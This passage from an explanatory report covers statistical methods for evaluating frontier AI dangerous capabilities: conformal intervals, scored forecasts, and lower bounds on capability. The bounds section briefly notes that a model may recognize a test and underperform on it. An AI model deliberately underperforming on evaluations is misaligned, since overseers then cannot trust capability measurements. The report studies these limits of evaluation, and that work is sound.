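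The remedy is to rank the errors separately for each group, but each group then needs at least nine past errors. Guaranteeing coverage for every individual case is not feasible. Suppose that cases differ in a continuous feature, such as the computing power used in training, and that the evaluator assumes only that they are independent draws from one distribution. Tibshirani and colleagues prove that a method with 90% coverage at every value of the feature must have intervals that average at least 90% of the scale, or 90 points on a test scored from 0 to 100. An evaluator could get the same coverage and average width by giving the whole scale as the interval nine times out of ten and an empty interval otherwise.

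The 90% is also an average over the past errors that an evaluator might have collected. Once the 19 errors are in hand, the half-width is fixed at 16 points, and the share of future errors below 16 points could be more or less than 90%. If the errors are independent draws from one continuous distribution, this share has a known distribution of its own:

coverage given the past errors ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k).

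For 19 errors and a 90% target, this distribution is Beta(18, 2), which has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 6.5 points. As *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out, the standard guarantee controls only the mean, while the lower tail shows how often an evaluator will draw a set of past errors that gives coverage well below the target.

| Past errors | Error used for a 90% interval | Middle 90% of possible coverages | Chance that coverage is below 80% |
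|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | largest | 72% to 99% | 13% |
| 19 | 18th smallest | 77% to 98% | 8% |
| 99 | 90th smallest | 85% to 94% | 0.3% |

Angelopoulos and Bates suggest calibrating on about 1,000 past cases, which usually keeps the coverage of a 90% interval between 88% and 92%. An evaluator of frontier models has only one short history of past errors and can't average coverage over many such histories. With 19 past models, a "90%" interval might contain the true result only 80% of the time, and the evaluator would need many more models to find out.

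Finally, the interval is for the next recorded score, not the best obtainable one. If every test in the record used the same weak tools, the predictions and the results will both be too low, and the errors won't show it. An evaluator could avoid this by predicting a different outcome, such as the best score anyone obtains from the model within a year of its release. The errors would then include whatever part of the elicitation gap that year of work revealed. But the evaluator would have to wait a year for each outcome, and someone would have to keep testing old models.

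### BenchPress

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, applied conformal prediction to public scores for 84 AI models on 133 benchmarks. Most models had scores on only some of the benchmarks, so the table contained 2,604 scores and was 23% full. Their system, BenchPress, predicts each missing score from the model's general level, the benchmark's general level and a correction based on two further factors. When they hid known scores and predicted them, the median error was 4.6 points.

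Some scores are harder to predict than others, so BenchPress doesn't give every prediction the same interval. A small neural network estimates the likely size r of each error. It looks at how much several prediction methods disagree, and at how much data there is on the model, the benchmark and others like them. The calibration step then ranks the ratios |error|/r instead of the errors, takes their 90th percentile q, and sets the interval to

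predicted score ± q × r.

The intervals were typically 20 points wide at the 80% level, 27 at 90% and 35 at 95%. For comparison, 12 successes in 40 tasks give a 90% confidence interval about 24 points wide. The two kinds of interval have different targets, but it is impressive that a prediction made without running the test can be nearly as precise as a small test.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos checked coverage in a separate experiment with 80% intervals. They took the 23 benchmarks with at least 30 known scores, hid ten scores on each, and revealed between 5 and 20 of the others. Between 79.8% and 80.0% of the intervals contained the hidden score, which is close to perfect calibration. The median width fell from 32 points with 5 revealed scores to 23 points with 20. However, the task was to fill gaps in a table. The models with hidden scores had results on other benchmarks in the table, and the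 errors used for calibration came from the same period as the errors being predicted.

A harder test used 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1. For each one, BenchPress trained only on the 23 to 59 models released earlier, then used a few of the new model's scores to predict the rest. The typical median error was 9.2 points after one revealed score, 4.8 after five and 2.6 after ten. These figures understate the prediction error because revealed scores count as errors of zero. Grok 3 Beta, for example, had 21 known scores, so its median error of 0.5 points after ten reveals is roughly the smallest error among the 11 scores BenchPress had to predict.

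For these 27 models, Zeng and Papailiopoulos report only median errors, not how many intervals contained the later score. Coverage on models newer than the training data therefore remains untested. It can't be inferred from the median, because a 90% interval depends on the largest tenth of the errors. With a median of 4.8 points, a tenth of the errors could exceed 12 points, or a tenth could exceed 30.

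Other results in the same work suggest that errors on new models are different. The median error after one revealed score was 9.2 points, twice the median for hidden scores, so intervals calibrated on hidden scores would probably be too narrow for a new model about which little is known. Predictions for the newest third of models were significantly worse when BenchPress learned from the oldest third than when it learned from the middle third. The typical error also varied about 40-fold between models, so errors on the same model are similar to each other. As a result, 2,604 scores from 84 models provide much less evidence about a new model than 2,604 independent cases would. The same problem arises when tasks come from only a few hacking competitions.

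Few of the 133 benchmarks measure dangerous capabilities. The table includes CyberGym, which tests whether models can trigger known software flaws, but most of the scores are for mathematics, coding, general agent tasks and knowledge. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also warn that BenchPress can't reliably predict the scores of a model whose pattern of strengths has no close match among earlier models. Dangerous capability evaluations most need to catch models of this kind.

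### A model ahead of the trend

The main objection to conformal prediction for frontier models is that new models are not exchangeable with earlier ones. Developers build each model to do things that earlier models couldn't, often with new training methods. Past prediction errors may therefore be a poor guide to the errors on a new model.

Claude Mythos Preview is the best recent example. Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and compared models with the linear trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval of 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic's own researchers,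 Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), call Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits a "step-change" over earlier frontier models.

The UK AI Security Institute also had to revise its forecasts. It tracks models' time horizon on cyber tasks, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes with a stated probability. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster rate. Over a year, the time horizon would grow by a factor of 2.8 at the older rate and 5.9 at the newer one. An interval calibrated while the older rate held would be centered far too low a year later.

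One result outside a 90% interval doesn't refute exchangeability, because the interval is supposed to miss one case in ten. If 20 errors are exchangeable, the newest has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest. The chance that the two newest are the two largest is only 1 in 190, so a run of surprises is stronger evidence against exchangeability. Tibshirani and colleagues show that a conformal interval leaves out exactly those scores that would lead a statistical test to reject exchangeability. A miss is therefore either one of the permitted 10% or a sign that conditions have changed, and a single miss isn't enough to tell which.

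The size of the jump is also uncertain. The low end of Epoch AI's interval is only three months, and people singled out Mythos Preview for analysis because it looked exceptional. The jump was in exploit development (turning a known flaw into a working attack). Epoch AI found it unclear how much better the model was at discovering flaws, because spending on the search had also risen.

Still, the episode shows two weaknesses that don't depend on the exact number of months. When progress speeds up, the misses tend to be on the dangerous side, with models scoring above their intervals. The 90% guarantee allows this because it treats misses above and below the interval the same. An evaluator can instead rank signed errors (actual minus predicted) and get an upper bound by the same proof, but that bound also relies on exchangeability.

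The other weakness is that the method works poorly for tests that are near their ceiling or new. Mythos Preview came close to the maximum on Cybench and CyberGym. Scores near a ceiling are easy to predict, so intervals for those tests could have had excellent coverage while the underlying ability jumped. Much of the visible gain was on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two newer tests that were still hard enough to separate the models. A new test has no record of past errors, so evaluators can't calibrate an interval for it until several models have taken it.

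### Methods for changing conditions

Statisticians have several ways to relax exchangeability. One of them, weighted conformal prediction, gives more weight to the past cases that most resemble the new one. The evaluator assigns a weight wᵢ to each past case i and a weight to the new case, then divides each weight by the total. The evaluator then adds up the weights in order from the smallest error to the largest, and the half-width is the error at which the sum first reaches at least 90%. The evaluator treats the new case's error as infinitely large, so its weight comes last. With 19 past cases and equal weights, each case has a weight of 1/20, so the half-width is the 18th smallest error, as before.

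If only the mix of cases has changed, the correct weight is the ratio

w(x) = probability of features x among new cases / probability of features x among past cases.

Coverage is then still guaranteed if the relation between features and scores has not changed. Suppose 5 of 19 past models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and all new models will be reasoning models too. The other 14 past models get a weight of zero, which leaves five errors, too few for a 90% interval. If a new model has a feature that no past model had, such as a much larger training run, no weights will help.

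An evaluator who doesn't know the ratios can simply give less weight to older models. Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues showed in 2023 how much coverage this can lose when the cases are not exchangeable. If the new case has weight 1 and the past cases have fixed weights between 0 and 1, then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢdᵢ, where w̃ᵢ = wᵢ/(w₁ + … + wₙ + 1).

Here dᵢ measures how much swapping past error i with the new error changes the joint distribution of the errors. It is the largest change in the probability of any event, so it lies between 0 and 1. If the errors are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and the original guarantee holds.

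Suppose that dᵢ is 0.3 for the ten oldest of 19 models and 0.05 for the nine most recent. With equal weights, the guaranteed coverage of a 90% interval falls by (10 × 0.3 + 9 × 0.05)/20, or about 17 points, to 73%. Dropping the ten oldest models raises the guaranteed coverage to 85.5%, but only nine errors remain, so the half-width becomes the largest of them. In practice nobody knows the dᵢ, and estimating them would require many models from the new period. If a new model is so different that every dᵢ is 1, the lower bound on coverage falls below zero, so there is no longer any guarantee.

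Gradually discounting older models also widens the interval. If each model counts 10% less than the one after it, the weights of all past models add up to less than 9 times the weight of the new one, however many there are. The new case then has more than 10% of the total weight, so a 90% interval always covers the whole scale. With a 5% discount and 19 past models, the evaluator has to use the largest past error. At that discount and four models a year, a model from two years ago would still count two thirds as much as the new one, which is a lot for such an old model.

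Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, doesn't need to know how conditions have changed. It adjusts the intervals after each outcome. Sabashvili (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting*, gives the rule as

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where α is the target miss rate, αₜ is the rate used for the interval at step t, errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers αₜ from 0.1 to 0.055. If there are now 20 past errors, the next half-width is the largest of them. A second miss lowers αₜ to 0.01, which would require 99 past errors, so the next interval covers the whole scale. Each success raises αₜ by only 0.005.

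The long-run guarantee follows from adding up these steps. When αₜ is zero or less, the interval covers the whole scale and can't miss. When αₜ is 1 or more, the interval is empty and always misses. This keeps αₜ between −γ and 1 + γ. If it starts at 0.1, the average miss rate after T outcomes therefore differs from 10% by at most

(0.9 + γ)/(γT).

This is true even if the cases change in the worst possible way. For γ = 0.05 the bound is 19/T, so guaranteeing an average within 5 points of the target takes 380 outcomes, or 19 years at 20 models a year. Actual coverage may settle much sooner, but the guarantee is of little use before then. Raising γ to 0.5 cuts the requirement to 56 outcomes, but a single miss then lowers αₜ to −0.35, and the intervals for the next eight models cover the whole scale. With either γ, the interval widens only after a miss, which is too late if the missed model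 crossed a threshold.

Evidence from other fields suggests that some of these methods work well with enough data. Sabashvili compared eight ways of computing 90% intervals on more than 3,000 series of monthly sales, forecasting up to 12 months ahead. Five of them, including adaptive conformal inference, reached 90% coverage on average. Of the three that fell short, two rely on assumptions about how errors depend on earlier errors. One assumes that this dependence fades quickly, and the other tries to learn its pattern.

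One of the simplest methods had the best interval score, which penalizes both width and misses. It applies split conformal prediction to a rolling window of recent errors and ranks them separately for each forecast distance, so that twelve-month intervals, for example, are based only on errors from twelve-month forecasts. Ordinary intervals based on a bell curve came second, ahead of adaptive conformal inference. Matching each forecast with errors from the same distance therefore mattered more than avoiding assumptions about the shape of the error distribution, which is the main attraction of conformal prediction.

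An evaluator of frontier models could copy the winning method, but would need at least nine past errors for each forecast distance. Collecting them from year-ahead forecasts that don't overlap would take nine years. Overlapping forecasts would provide errors sooner, but one model like Mythos Preview would then cause large errors in several of them at once. Another successful method pools many sales series and treats them as independent. Pooling benchmarks or developers in this way would have the same drawback as overlapping forecasts, because a new training technique can raise scores on many tests and spread between companies within months.

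## The case for scored forecasts

A forecaster can use information that appears in neither the test data nor the record of past errors. Suppose a forecaster has to predict in January the best score any AI model will reach on the 40 cyber tasks by December. They may know that a developer has adopted a new training method, that outside engineers are building better scaffolds, or that companies would rather not publish high scores on hacking tests. A formula fitted to earlier results can't use any of this until it has affected some scores. A forecaster can also give an interval for a quantity with no record, such as the best score anyone will get from a new model in the year after its release.

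Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which 421 people, most with some experience in AI, made predictions of this kind. The best score on *Cybench* was 35% at the time. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 62%, and the actual score was 82%. Some respondents had reasoned that developers would avoid reporting high scores because these would attract scrutiny. The survey also asked directly about capability thresholds. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high, and OpenAI did raise it.

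Judgment can be wrong, and experts' intervals are often too narrow. Scoring is meant to correct this. Forecasters commit to their intervals in advance and receive a penalty once the outcome is known, calculated so that their best strategy is to report what they believe.

### Why the obvious scores fail

A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecast, given the outcome. Let S(P, y) be the penalty for forecast P when the outcome is y. The rule is proper if a forecaster whose actual belief is Q can't expect a lower penalty from reporting anything else:

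average of S(Q, y) ≤ average of S(P, y) for every forecast P,

where both averages are over outcomes drawn from Q. It is strictly proper if only the honest forecast reaches the minimum. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the idea back at least to 1952.

Several natural ways of scoring intervals are not proper. If evaluators reward coverage alone, a forecaster can always answer "0% to 100%" and never miss. If they reward narrowness alone, the forecaster scores best by giving a single number.

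A score that combines coverage and width can also fail. Suppose a forecaster gains 1 point if the interval contains the outcome and loses 0.02 for each percentage point of width. If their belief is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, their honest 80% interval is about 51 percentage points wide. It gains 0.80 on average and loses 1.03, for a net score of -0.23. A zero-width interval scores 0, so this very uncertain forecaster does better by pretending to be certain. Whatever the penalty for width, a sufficiently uncertain forecaster will do better with a zero-width interval than an honest one. Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018) call this Casella's paradox, after the statistician George Casella, in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts*.

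### The interval score

The interval score avoids this by making the penalty for a miss depend on its size. Robert Winkler published an early version in 1972. For an interval from l to u with a stated miss rate α, it is

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval).

Lower scores are better. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so each point of width adds 1 to the score and each point by which the interval misses adds 10. For a 95% interval, each point by which it misses adds 40.

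To see why honesty minimizes the expected score, consider a forecaster choosing the upper end of an 80% interval. Raising it by a small step costs one step of width for certain. It saves ten steps if the outcome lies above the interval. The change is therefore worthwhile as long as the forecaster thinks there is more than a 10% chance of an outcome above u. In symbols, the expected score changes with u at the rate

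1 − (2/α) × P(outcome > u),

which is zero when P(outcome > u) = α/2. The same argument applies at the lower end. The best report therefore runs from the forecaster's true 10th percentile to their true 90th percentile. Nothing in the argument requires past and future models to be exchangeable, since it concerns only what the forecaster believes. *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) recommends proper scores such as this one for judging intervals when exchangeability fails.

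Suppose forecaster A gives an 80% interval of 25% to 35% for a model's score, and forecaster B gives 10% to 60%.

| Outcome | A (25% to 35%) | B (10% to 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 50 |
| 45% | 10 + 10 × 10 = 110 | 50 |

Suppose they make many such forecasts, B never misses, and each of A's misses is by 10 points. If A misses a share p of the time, A's average score is 10 + 100p. B's is always 50, so B does better once A misses more than 40% of the time. More generally, B does better when

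(A's miss rate) × (average size of a miss in points) > 4.

If A misses by an average of 20 points, A and B tie when A misses 20% of the time, the rate A promised. If the average miss is 5 points, A can miss 75% of the time and still beat B.

A better interval score doesn't prove better calibration. Suppose the outcomes follow a bell curve centered on 30% with a standard deviation of 10 points. Forecaster A's interval contains 38% of them and forecaster B's contains 98%, yet their average scores are almost the same, at about 50 and 51. A forecaster who knew the distribution would give an interval of 17% to 43% and average a better score of 35. Evaluators should therefore report coverage and average width alongside the score, to show that A's interval is too narrow and B's is too wide.

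Requiring the right coverage and then preferring the narrowest intervals can also reward bad forecasts. Gneiting and Raftery simulated a series whose next value was sometimes easy and sometimes hard to predict, and made 100,000 forecasts with each of several methods. The 95% intervals that reflected the true uncertainty had an average width of 4.00. A rival method had practically the same coverage and an average width of 3.79, but its intervals shrank to a single point when uncertainty was greatest. The interval score, for which lower is better, averaged 9.55 for the first method and 10.64 for the rival.

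The score can also compare the statistical methods described earlier. *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) scores intervals against the true success rate instead of the outcome, which is possible in simulations because the statistician chooses that rate. When a model with a true rate of 2% fails all 40 tasks, the usual formula gives a 95% interval of zero width, which scores 40 × 2 = 80, while the Wilson interval scores 8.8.

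### From one interval to a whole distribution

The interval score is built from a simpler penalty for a single quantile, called the pinball loss. If a forecaster states q as the quantile at level τ, the loss is

- τ × (y − q) if the outcome y is at or above q
- (1 − τ) × (q − y) if the outcome is below q.

For a 95th percentile, the pinball loss is 0.95 for each point by which the outcome exceeds the forecast and 0.05 for each point by which it falls short. An evaluator who mainly wants to avoid underestimating a model can ask for and score only this percentile. The interval score is the sum of the pinball losses at both ends of an interval, multiplied by 2/α. When the outcome is 45%, the loss is 0.1 × 20 = 2 at A's lower end and 0.9 × 10 = 9 at its upper end, so the interval score is 10 × 11 = 110, as in the table.

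One interval reveals little about the rest of a forecaster's beliefs. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions of cases and deaths in the United States, therefore asked each team for a median and 11 intervals, from 10% to 98%. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, describe how the hub combines them into a weighted interval score:

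WIS = [½ × |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × (score of interval k)] / (K + ½),

where m is the median, K is the number of intervals and αₖ is the stated miss rate of interval k. The weights keep the 98% interval, with its charge of 100 per point missed, from dominating the total. The result is in the same units as the forecast, and with no intervals at all it is just the distance between the median and the outcome. It also splits into a part for width, a part for predicting too high and a part for predicting too low, so evaluators can see whether a forecaster keeps underestimating new models.

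With many evenly spaced intervals, the weighted interval score approaches the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which judges a complete distribution. Let F(x) be the forecast probability that the outcome is at most x. The score is

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx,

where 1{x ≥ y} is 1 if x is at least as large as the outcome and 0 otherwise. This is the curve that a perfect forecaster would have drawn, and the score adds up the squared gaps between it and the forecast.

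All these scores give credit for being close. The logarithmic score, the main alternative, depends only on the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. Bracher and colleagues give an example where the two approaches disagree. One forecast has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, the other has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27, and the outcome is 190. The second forecast gets the better weighted interval score (88 against 104, where lower is better) because it was nearer. The first gets the better logarithmic score because its wider spread made 190 slightly less implausible.

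Bracher and colleagues argue that the nearer forecast would have been more useful to a hospital planning its beds, but that the logarithmic score may be better when a single badly misguided forecast would have severe consequences. Dangerous capabilities are arguably such a case. But the logarithmic score is infinitely bad for a forecaster who gave the outcome a probability of zero, and capping it to avoid this makes it improper.

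### Raw and logarithmic scales

The scale matters too. Suppose two forecasters give 80% intervals for a model's time horizon, and the outcome is 12 hours.

| Forecaster | Interval | Score in hours | Score in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2 to 16 hours | 14 | 3 |
| D | 8 to 32 hours | 24 | 2 |

Both intervals contain the outcome, so each score is the interval's width. C scores better on the raw scale, but D scores better on a logarithmic scale, where going from 2 hours to 4 counts as much as going from 16 to 32.

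*Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) found the same effect in real forecasts. They scored seven models' predictions of COVID-19 cases and deaths across Europe on both raw and logarithmic scales. The models' ranking on any one forecast mostly stayed the same, but their relative average performance changed considerably. Large countries and epidemic peaks dominated the raw averages, while the logarithmic scores penalized models more for missing the start of an upswing.

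When a quantity grows exponentially, scoring forecasts on the raw scale penalizes underestimating growth less than overestimating it, and this bias matters for safety. If the true time horizon is 8 hours, a forecast one doubling too low is off by 4 hours, and one that is a doubling too high is off by 8. A logarithmic scale penalizes the two errors equally, so it is the better default for time horizons.

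A logarithmic scale is less suitable for success rates, because many dangerous capability tests end with a success rate of zero, which has no logarithm. Adding a small constant to every value before taking logarithms solves this, but the choice of constant affects the rankings. Evaluators should choose the scale before any outcomes arrive, and apply it to the forecasts and outcomes rather than to the finished scores. Bosse and colleagues show that taking logarithms of the scores makes the scoring rule improper, and in their simulation this rewarded overconfident models.

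### An "80% interval" can mean several things

Askanazi and colleagues argue that comparing interval forecasts may be an unsolvable problem, because "an 80% interval" doesn't specify a pair of endpoints. A forecaster could run it from the 10th percentile to the 90th, run it from the bottom of the scale to the 80th, or choose the shortest range with an 80% chance of containing the outcome. The shortest range is the same as the one between the 10th and 90th percentiles if the forecaster's beliefs follow a symmetric bell curve, but not if they are lopsided.

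Their example uses 75% intervals and a distribution concentrated near zero, similar to a sensible belief about a model that rarely succeeds. The shortest 75% interval runs from 0% to 13%. Another interval, from about 2% to 21%, is longer and contains the outcome only 70% of the time, yet it gets the better average interval score, 26 against 29 (lower scores are better). A forecaster who reports the shortest 75% interval, as the evaluator asked, therefore scores worse than one who reports a longer interval with too little coverage.

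The remedy is to ask for percentiles. In the same example, the interval between the 12.5th and 87.5th percentiles, about 1% to 19%, scores better than both of the others. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020) confirm part of the objection in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*. Under realistic conditions, no scoring rule can make the shortest interval the best report, and none works if forecasters may choose any interval with the stated coverage. But scoring rules do work for equal-tailed intervals, which leave the same probability on each side. For these, the interval score is essentially the only proper scoring rule that treats both sides alike and doesn't change when every value shifts by the same amount.

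Askanazi and colleagues conclude instead that forecasters should give whole distributions rather than intervals. A median and several pairs of percentiles provide most of the information in a whole distribution. Their objection to intervals still applies to anyone who scores intervals collected from published reports, because those intervals may not be equal-tailed. Conformal intervals built from absolute errors are one example.

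### Too few outcomes

Scores are noisy, and few frontier models are released each year. Suppose A misses half the time, always by 10 points, and B never misses. A scores either 10 or 110, averaging 60 with a standard deviation of 50, while B always scores 50. Detecting this 10-point difference 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate, takes about 196 independent forecasts. With one forecast per model and 20 models a year, collecting them would take nearly ten years.

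Asking several questions about each model helps less than it seems to, because errors on the same model are correlated, as they were for BenchPress. Bracher and colleagues note that the most common test for comparing forecasters has no widely accepted extension to forecasts that depend on each other in this way.

Forecasts in this field can be tested quickly. In the survey for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) predicted the longest time horizon at 80% success that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The groups' medians were between 3 and 4 hours. While the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. A forecaster whose interval ended below that would have learned within three weeks that it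 was too low.

AI models reduce the work of forecasting, but they don't make the outcomes used to score forecasts more frequent. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 questions about numbers in the news, and scored the intervals on a logarithmic scale. No model's intervals contained the outcome 90% of the time. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that its AI system matched superforecasters on one set of questions but trailed prediction markets on a harder one. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, the best human forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus still beat individual AI systems. An evaluator could use AI systems to produce a baseline forecast for every test, and pay people to improve on it.

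Forecasts can also be scored only if their outcomes are clear. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, argues that a dated forecast is a claim about one version of a measurement system. In the 2025 survey, a question about persuasion risk had no answer because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework. The result for RE-Bench came from only five of its seven machine learning research problems. Forecasters also had to predict the best *reported* score on Cybench, so their accuracy depended partly on guessing whether companies would publish their results. Question writers can prevent much of this by specifying the test version, the scaffold, the computing budget and who will run the test.

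### Catastrophes that never resolve

Nobody can wait for a catastrophe before scoring the people who predicted it, and proper scores give forecasters little incentive to report their true beliefs about rare events anyway. The Brier score, a standard proper rule for yes-or-no questions, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. A forecaster who believes a disaster has a 0.1% chance but reports 1%, ten times their actual estimate, increases their expected penalty by only (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008. Brehmer and Gneiting also point to earlier proofs that no scoring rule can elicit certain features of a distribution's extreme tail.

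A panel can settle a forecasting question that has no agreed test. The Forecasting Research Institute wanted forecasts of when artificial general intelligence would exist, so it asked for the chance that more than half of its panelists would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. This makes the question answerable, but forecasters are then predicting their colleagues' opinions, and the experts' median date was 2050.

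For dangerous capabilities, it is better to score forecasts of the steps that come before harm. Evaluators will know whether a model solves a set of cyber tasks, or whether further elicitation raises its score by 20 points within six months, long before they know whether it contributes to a disaster. A forecasting record on such questions tests part of the argument for a low risk estimate, but it can't test the remaining step from a capability to actual harm.

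### Forecasts that change the decision

If forecasters expect a model to be very useful to attackers, the developer may withhold it, and the predicted attacks never happen. Forecasts that influence their own outcomes are called performative, and the usual proof that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe doesn't apply to them.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, count a forecast as honest only if it still matches the forecaster's beliefs after people have reacted to it. They prove that for every strictly proper rule there are situations in which exactly one forecast meets this standard, yet a different forecast has a better expected score. In their simulations, errors of more than 5–10% were common. If a question has only two possible outcomes and the forecast's influence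 is limited, a suitable rule can make the distortion as small as the designer wants. This is impossible for questions with more than two outcomes, such as what score a model will get on a test. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also shows that proper rules can reward experts for using their predictions to manipulate events.

Forecasters can instead give one interval for each decision, such as "if the developer releases the model" and "if the developer withholds it". *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves that correct forecasts of this kind exist if the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision. It also proves that ordinary proper scores still don't reliably elicit them.

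Suppose a forecaster's uncertainty has a standard deviation of 10 points if the model is released and 2 points if it is withheld. With honest 80% intervals, the average interval score, where lower is better, is about 35 after a release and 7 otherwise. The forecaster can lower this score by about 28 points by exaggerating the danger until the developer withholds the model. Nobody will score the exaggerated forecast, because the release it describes never happens. Boeken and colleagues propose rewarding forecasters partly according to how well the decision turns out for the person making it. That would work for a company's own staff only if the company also bore the harm to others.

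The risk that a forecast will affect the outcome it predicts is much smaller for test results than for harm in the world. Forecasters can submit sealed intervals before an evaluation, and the evaluator can open them after recording the model's score. The forecasts then can't change how hard anyone works on elicitation, or whether the developer goes ahead. Sealed forecasts can't inform the decision about that model either, but their accuracy shows whose judgment deserves weight when the next decision must rely on an unsealed forecast.

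## The case for reporting bounds instead of intervals

Breaking into a test system proves that a model can do it, but a failure shows only that the model did not succeed with the tools, computing budget and number of attempts it was given. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds.

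The main example is GPT-4 Turbo on CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. The model at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. A later project called Naptime gave the same model a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% with one attempt each and 100% with several. If the 5% had come from 40 tasks, the 95% Wilson interval would have run from about 1% to 17%. That interval would have been statistically correct, but treating 17% as the most the model could do would have badly underestimated it.

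Sampling error can make a score too high or too low, but weak elicitation can only make it too low. Most of the uncertainty about the best obtainable performance is therefore above the observed score, which a two-sided interval centered on that score doesn't show. A model may also recognize a test or underperform on it, in which case a lower bound is still valid but may be far below what the model can do.

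On this view, an evaluator whose model solved 12 of 40 cyber tasks should report a one-sided 95% lower bound, which is about 18% by the exact method. The evaluator can compute this bound from the data, but any upper bound needs a separate argument about how much better someone else could get the model to perform.

### A model of missed dangers

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* gives a mathematical version of this view. It places all dangers on one scale, which runs from 0 to 10 in its examples. An AI system has a true danger level Y, and the estimate ŷ is the highest level that any test detects. Tests for levels above Y always fail, so the estimate is never too high. How far it falls short depends on the test sensitivity r(u), the rate at which the tests detect danger around level u:

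P(ŷ ≤ y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to Y.

This is the probability that every test between y and the true level misses. If the sensitivity is a constant k, the chance of underestimating the danger by more than d levels is e^(−kd), and the average underestimate approaches 1/k levels as systems become more capable.

In one example the danger threshold is at level 5, and AI systems advance steadily to level 10. With k = 2, evaluators detect the crossing after an average of half a level of further progress. With k = 0.5 the average delay is about 1.5 levels, and there is an 8% chance that they never detect it. The results are much worse if evaluators run out of hard tests. When the sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, the chance of missing the crossing altogether rises to

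e^(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)) = 41%.

Anyone who knew the sensitivity k could use the same formula to calculate an upper bound. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the true level is below the highest detected level plus 3/k at least 95% of the time. This margin is 1.5 levels for k = 2, 6 levels for k = 0.5, and 30 levels for k = 0.1, which is three times the length of the scale. More attempts at the same weak tests would not necessarily reduce the margin, because it depends on how likely the tests are to reveal a capability that the model has.

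Nobody knows k for a real set of tests. The paper considers published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, another testing organization, and concludes that sensitivities are hard to infer from either. Real evaluations also don't fit well on a single scale of danger. The formula is most useful for showing what a developer must assume when it treats a failed test as reassuring.

### Declared assumptions

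Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that regulators make developers publish such assumptions and defend them before outside experts. For a model that already exists, they list three:

- The evaluators have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the dangerous tasks they stand for.
- The evaluators have adequately elicited the model's capabilities.

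Claims about future models require more assumptions. For example, developers have to assume that warning signs will appear far enough ahead of the dangerous capability for someone to act on them. They also have to assume that their forecasts are accurate, but Barnett and Thiergart say no one yet has a track record to support this.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify the three assumptions about existing models when the risk is misuse by people. Evaluators then only have to get more out of the model than attackers could, and the developer can help by giving them a version without safety training or letting them retrain it. This advantage disappears if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or someone steals them. When the risk is an AI system acting on its own, evaluators would have to get close to the limit of what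 the model can do, and Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to show that evaluators have done so.

One proposal would have regulators halt development if a developer can't justify its assumptions. Its proponents also say that several assumptions about future models can't be justified at present, so the rule could stop most frontier development. People who want developers to prove safety before proceeding may accept this, but it is a strong objection for people who want evidence of danger before stopping anyone. Even without this rule, developers can declare their assumptions, and readers would still learn what a safety claim depends on.

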